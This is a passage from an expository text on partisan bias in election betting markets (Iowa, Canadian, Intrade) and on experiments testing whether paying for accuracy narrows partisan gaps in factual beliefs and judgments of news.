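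The traders bought and sold *vote-share contracts*, which paid $2.50 multiplied by a candidate's share of the popular vote. If a Dukakis contract cost $1.20, the price implied that he would win 1.20/2.50, or 48%, of the vote. He won 45.4%, so each contract paid $1.14, and anyone who had bought one at $1.20 and held it until the election lost six cents. Traders could buy a complete set, with one contract for each candidate, for $2.50. Because the vote shares add up to 100%, a set always paid back $2.50, so one trader's profit was another's loss.

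A share pays the same whichever candidate its owner wants to win, so supporters of the two candidates would buy and sell in roughly the same way if they had the same expectations. Forsythe and colleagues asked traders whom they preferred, then calculated the shares each group bought minus the shares it sold on each day it traded.

| | Bush shares per day | Dukakis shares per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bush supporters as a group | +1.12 | −2.26 |
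| Dukakis supporters as a group | −1.59 | +2.01 |

Supporters of each candidate bought his shares and sold his opponent's. The difference between the two groups is clear for Dukakis shares and borderline statistically significant for Bush shares. The sums were tiny, since two Dukakis shares were worth about $2.30. On average, 68% of the Dukakis supporters who traded his shares on a given day bought more than they sold, as did 62% of the Bush supporters who traded Bush shares, so the pattern did not come from a few large traders.

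The researchers also telephoned traders after each debate to ask who had won. Forsythe and colleagues give the answers in a later survey of election markets:

| Debate | Bush supporters: Republican won | Bush supporters: Democrat won | Dukakis supporters: Republican won | Dukakis supporters: Democrat won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First presidential | 48% | 19% | 5% | 69% |
| Vice-presidential | 29% | 51% | 0% | 94% |
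| Second presidential | 78% | 4% | 20% | 41% |

The remaining traders saw no winner or had no opinion. Half of Bush's supporters thought his running mate, Dan Quayle, had lost to Lloyd Bentsen, so what happened on stage clearly mattered. But supporters of the two candidates disagreed widely about every debate, and their trades followed their judgments. In the two days after the first debate, people who thought Bush had won raised the Bush portion of their holdings by 4.8 percentage points, and people who thought Dukakis had won lowered it by 4.0. The shifts after the other two debates went the same way but were smaller. Judging by the published standard errors, only the difference between the two groups after the first debate is clearly larger than chance would produce.

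A Dukakis supporter can reasonably find Dukakis's arguments better, since she probably agreed with them beforehand. But she is wrong if she assumes that undecided voters heard the debate as she did.

### Canadian traders and their parties

In 1993 the researchers helped run a similar market on the Canadian election, in which a contract paid according to a party's share of seats in the House of Commons. They measured what traders held at the close by setting aside complete sets of contracts, which are equivalent to cash, and valuing the rest at closing prices.

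| Party | Share of all traders' holdings | Share of its own supporters' holdings | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 50.2% | 62.5% | 33 |
| Reform | 16.7% | 35.8% | 25 |
| Progressive Conservative | 9.7% | 31.5% | 30 |
| New Democratic | 4.9% | 17.4% | 17 |

Supporters of the New Democrats put more than three times as large a share of their money into their party as traders in general did, but over 80% of their holdings were still in other parties. Like supporters of minor candidates in surveys, they were more hopeful than everyone else but still recognized how weak their party was. The exception to the pattern was the Bloc Québécois, whose only supporter in the sample held none of its contracts.

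### What a bet can and cannot reveal

People sometimes bet against the outcome they want as insurance. A Dukakis supporter who dreads a Bush presidency could buy Bush shares so that she would at least make some money if he won. Forsythe and colleagues imagine arms-makers buying shares in a pacifist candidate to cover the income they would lose if he won. Such hedging would lead supporters to buy the other side's shares, but the Iowa and Canadian traders did the reverse. With about $25 at stake, hedging can hardly have mattered to most of them. If a few did hedge, the traders' beliefs leaned toward their own side a little more than their trades suggest.

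Loyalty is a more serious rival explanation, because it leads to the same trades as wishful thinking. A supporter may enjoy owning shares in her candidate enough to accept a small expected loss. One Iowa trader sold all his Bush and Dukakis shares to buy shares in Jesse Jackson, which were worthless by then, and later said he wanted to "send a message to Jesse". Few traders went that far, but a camp's trades favored its candidate by only a couple of dollars a day, so its members could have traded that way without overestimating his chances by much.

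Even if the bets were sincere, they don't prove wishful thinking, because traders with like-minded friends could overestimate their candidate's support without it. Forsythe and colleagues attribute the lean in traders' holdings toward their preferred candidate to the false consensus effect.

### Accurate prices from biased traders

On the eve of the 1988 election, prices on the Iowa market implied that Bush would win 53.2% of the vote and Dukakis 45.2%. The actual figures were 53.2% and 45.4%. It is surprising that the prices were so close to the result if they came from the trades of biased people.

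Forsythe and colleagues reject the explanation that the two camps' errors cancelled out, because the traders were split almost evenly, with Dukakis's supporters slightly ahead, while the country favoured Bush by eight points. If traders had simply bet their own preferences, the price would have shown a tie. But this argument only rules out traders who ignore everything except their own wishes. If two evenly matched camps started from the same polls and each raised its forecast for its own candidate by three points, their errors could still cancel out and produce an accurate price, just as averaging supporters' forecasts can pick the right winner.

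Their preferred explanation is that a few unbiased people set the price. They looked for traders who, on at least three days in the last three weeks, had made offers to buy or sell very close to the market price. The 22 *marginal traders* they found had invested $56 on average, compared with $21 for the rest, and had a median annualised return of 9.6%, compared with zero. In principle, these traders could buy Dukakis shares cheaply from Bush supporters and sell them to Dukakis supporters at a profit, which would keep the price near its true value.

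Forsythe and colleagues report that the marginal traders showed no bias, since Bush and Dukakis supporters among them did not differ significantly in what they bought. The evidence for this is weaker for Dukakis shares than for Bush shares. For Bush shares, the daily gap between the two camps was 0.6 shares, against 2.7 among the other traders. For Dukakis shares, it was 2.5 against 3.0, so the marginal traders leaned almost as much as the rest. That gap fell short of significance because it varied so much from day to day. The marginal traders' higher returns are better evidence that they judged the election well, but people who already know more about politics may also invest more.

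Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, question whether markets predict elections better than polls. Over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the Iowa market price missed the final vote by 2.4 percentage points on an average day, compared with 4.5 points for the latest poll. But a poll measures how people would vote now, and early leads usually shrink. Erikson and Wlezien therefore used earlier elections to estimate how much of a lead survives until the vote. About 200 days before the election, less than 40% of it does, so a candidate polling at 60% should expect about 54% of the vote. Near election day, about 80% survives.

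Polls adjusted in this way missed by 2.1 points on average, and a weekly average of the adjusted polls missed by 1.7. In 1988, the year of the marginal traders, the adjusted polls were closer than the market on 72% of days. In a second kind of Iowa market, where a contract paid $1 if the candidate won the popular vote and nothing otherwise, the adjusted polls beat the price on 87% of days from 1992 to 2004. Traders in that market overestimated the chances of long shots and underestimated those of likely winners. Supporters who keep betting on a losing candidate would produce this pattern, but Erikson and Wlezien think traders simply expected more surprises than campaigns produce.

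The market's price on the eve of the 1988 election was very accurate, but these results show that a market of partisans did no better than a sensible reading of the polls. Its accuracy therefore does not prove that the partisans' biases had disappeared, though the results do not directly contradict the marginal-trader account.

### Traders who never change sides

One-sided betting is also common where much more money is at stake than in the tiny Iowa market. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined every transaction in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, an Irish exchange that handled more than $230 million in bets on that election. Of the 5,906 accounts that traded in Barack Obama or Mitt Romney, 87% bet in only one direction. These accounts made up about a third of the trading volume. Only 6% of traders showed little or moderate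 preference for one side.

Rothschild and Sethi take this as evidence of widespread wishful thinking. In theory, someone who trades for two years and always backs Romney must think throughout that the market underrates him. But 55% of Intrade traders made fewer than ten trades, and 12% made only one, so they had no chance to change sides. Frequent traders are better evidence, and many of them were also heavily one-sided. Intrade did not reveal who its customers were, so nobody knows whether those who backed Romney wanted him to win. Rothschild and Sethi acknowledge that people who get pleasure from owning their candidate's contract would look exactly like people with extreme beliefs.

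The largest such trader lost almost $7 million on Romney. On election day, he placed offers so large that they held Romney's price near 30 cents on the dollar for hours, while prices on a rival exchange, Betfair, moved freely. He withdrew the offers as the polls closed in Colorado, the last swing state to finish voting. If he had only wanted to bet on Romney, he could have done so more cheaply on Betfair. The contracts would also have been poor insurance for a stock portfolio, because share prices that autumn did not follow the candidates' chances as they had in 2004. Rothschild and Sethi suspect that he was trying to keep up the campaign's morale and donations, but they cannot rule out that he believed in Romney and found Betfair too inconvenient.

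A large bet therefore may not reflect what the bettor believes, since a rich enough partisan can treat losses as a campaign expense. Intrade stopped trading in 2013, and people who bet on elections today may have a different mix of motives.

### Questions that have correct answers

Partisans also disagree about recorded facts. In surveys, for example, supporters of the president's party tend to report better economic conditions than opponents do. The two groups may really hold different beliefs, or people may be using the question to praise or criticise the president.

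Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked two nationally representative samples factual questions about politics. They offered some people money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both treatments significantly reduced the differences between the parties. The effect of the appeal suggests that many people had been treating a factual question as a request for their opinion, more than lying for their side. They either knew the answer that was less flattering to their party or could have worked it out.

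Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two experiments in which they paid participants for correct answers and also for answering "don't know". Small payments of both kinds sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. The payment for "don't know" matters because without it, someone who has no idea of the answer loses nothing by picking the one that flatters her party. Suppose a question has five possible answers and a correct one earns $1. A person who is guessing expects to earn 20 cents whichever answer she picks. If "don't know" earns 30 cents, picking the flattering answer costs her ten cents on average. Many participants answered "don't know", so Bullock and colleagues concluded that Americans know little about politics but often realise it. They think the apparent gulf in factual beliefs "may be more illusory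 than real".

### Headlines and unfamiliar claims

Partisan gaps were harder to close in later experiments that asked people to judge whether political news was true. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, participants judged 16 headlines, half of them true. Half suited Democrats and half suited Republicans. The researchers measured bias as the number of headlines a person believed that suited their own party, minus the number they believed that suited the other party. Bias averaged 1.91 among unpaid participants and 1.31, or 31% less, among those who could earn up to $1 for accuracy.

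Payment worked mainly by making people more willing to believe true news that favoured the other side. Unpaid participants believed 38% of these headlines, while paid participants believed 52%. Their belief in false headlines that favoured their own side did not fall significantly.

Paid participants may have been giving the answer they expected fact-checkers to give, without believing it. In their fourth experiment, Rathje and colleagues therefore gave some people a short text instead of a bonus. It said that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content damages one's reputation. Acceptance of true headlines that went against people's politics rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% among people who were paid. People who read the text had no financial reason to give the official answer, so at least part of the effect seems to come from thinking harder or answering more honestly.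 But they expected feedback on their accuracy, which may have encouraged them to guess what the researchers thought.

Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) argue in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* that earlier experiments relied too much on claims that people had already seen or could check against well-known figures. They wrote 20 short messages based on academic findings that few people would know, and reversed half to make them false. In the first study, 350 people either received a fixed fee or gained ten cents for each message they judged correctly and lost ten cents for each mistake. The table shows how often they judged a message to be true.

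| | Fixed fee: message fits own politics | Fixed fee: message conflicts | Paid for accuracy: message fits own politics | Paid for accuracy: message conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True messages | 68% | 40% | 66% | 47% |
| False messages | 52% | 26% | 42% | 25% |

Payment reduced the partisan difference by about a third. When Stein and colleagues raised the stake to $1.50 per message in a second study of 402 people, the reduction was only 22%. The second group came from a different online platform, so this does not show that more money works less well, but it is hard to argue that the stakes in the first study were too low.

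A third study tested whether participants were unsure and guessed in line with their politics. Calling a message false now earned nothing and cost nothing. In one version, calling a true message true earned 50 cents and calling a false one true cost $1.50, so calling a message true was worthwhile only for someone more than 75% sure of it. If participants had been guessing, they should have called nearly everything false, and the partisan gap should have disappeared. Instead it shrank by about 40%, so many participants were evidently quite confident in the beliefs that suited their politics.

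Payment removed between a fifth and a third of the partisan difference both in Rathje and colleagues' experiments with headlines and in Stein and colleagues' experiments with new claims. The two sets of experiments are usually contrasted because Rathje and colleagues stress the bias that payment removed, while Stein and colleagues stress the bias that remained. Both teams found a smaller reduction than Bullock and colleagues did with better-known facts.

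The partisan gap that remains when correct answers are paid is probably sincere, but not necessarily motivated. A conservative who has read for years that immigration raises crime may judge a new claim about immigration by what she already believes, without any wish to flatter her party.

### Trusting the news that suits one's party

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler rules out this explanation by asking people whether a message about their own guess is true, a test he also used on good news about leukaemia. About 1,000 Americans took part in 2018. In one question, he told them that 54 in every million Americans were victims of murder or manslaughter in 2008, before Obama became president, and asked for the figure in 2016, at the end of his presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would want the answer to be high and Democrats would want it to be low. Each participant gave the number that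 she thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below, and the closer she came, the better her chance of winning a $10 prize.

Next, the participant read that the answer was "greater" or "less" than her guess. She then estimated, under a proper scoring rule, the probability that this message came from True News, which is always right, rather than Fake News, which is always wrong.

Suppose that she says 50 and reads "greater". By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the truth is above 50.

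- If the source is True News, it says "greater" when the truth is above 50, which she thinks has a 50% chance.
- If the source is Fake News, it says "greater" when the truth is below 50, which she also thinks has a 50% chance.

Both sources are equally likely to send this message, so it should not change her mind about which one sent it. If she began by thinking the two sources equally likely, she should still say 50%. The same holds if the message says "less". The news she has followed makes no difference, because her guess already reflects it. Underreacting to evidence makes no difference either, because the message contains no evidence about its source.

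Participants still thought that messages favouring their party were 9.1 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it (margin of error about 1.2 points). The gap appeared on eight of the nine political topics, which included climate change, gun laws and racial discrimination, and was larger among stronger partisans. Participants' ratings of messages on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell between the two, so people seem both to favour pleasing news and to resist unwelcome news. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

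This led people to trust Fake News about six points more than True News on political questions. Their first guesses already tended to err in their party's direction. A false message pushed them further that way, and they found it more believable than a true message that would have corrected them.

Thaler's payments only partly rule out cheering, because small exaggerations cost almost nothing under this kind of scoring rule. A loyal participant could still have shaded her answers toward her party. He has better evidence from the half of participants who could revise their original guesses, for money, after seeing the message. They were more likely to follow a message that favoured their party. Thaler argues that someone who was only making a statement would have made it in her first guess and had no reason to move further. But a participant could still have made a statement both times.

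A nine-point difference is also modest, such as rating pleasing messages at 55% and unwelcome ones at 46%. Large partisan gaps in belief would have to come from many such small biases adding up over time or from other sources, such as people seeing different news.

### Why payment changes answers about facts more than forecasts

Whether a payment can discourage partisans from cheering for their party depends on what they privately believe. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a correct one earns $1. The table shows how much a partisan loses on average by giving the answer that suits her party instead of the one she thinks is more likely to be correct.

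| Private belief | Chance that the party's answer is right | Average cost of giving it |
|---|---|---|
| She knows the fact, and it is unwelcome | 5% | 90 cents |
| She expects her side to lose a close election | 45% | 10 cents |
| She has no idea | 50% | Nothing |

On familiar facts, such as whether unemployment has risen, many partisans know a better answer than the one that favors their party, so payment for correct answers gives them a strong reason to be honest. Few people are in that position before a close election. A dollar for a correct prediction gives a voter little reason to pick the other candidate if she thinks her own is slightly behind, and no reason if she thinks the race is tied. Even with a $50 prize, most football fans still picked their own team.

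Payment can also encourage people to think harder, which helps when there is better evidence to find, as it did for the people who counted dots. Someone answering a question about the economy may remember a figure she had ignored, but a voter predicting next week's election has no such figure to remember.

The results for unfamiliar claims support this explanation. Those claims had factual answers that already existed, but participants had no way of knowing them, and most of the partisan gap remained when participants were paid for correct answers. Whether people know more than they first say seems to matter more than whether a question concerns the past or the future.

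The studies compared here used different people and prizes, and the 2020 election study paid everyone. A direct test would ask the same partisans about known facts, unfamiliar facts and a coming election, and pay a random half of them for correct answers. If the explanation is right, payment should close most of the gap on known facts and much less of it on the other two.
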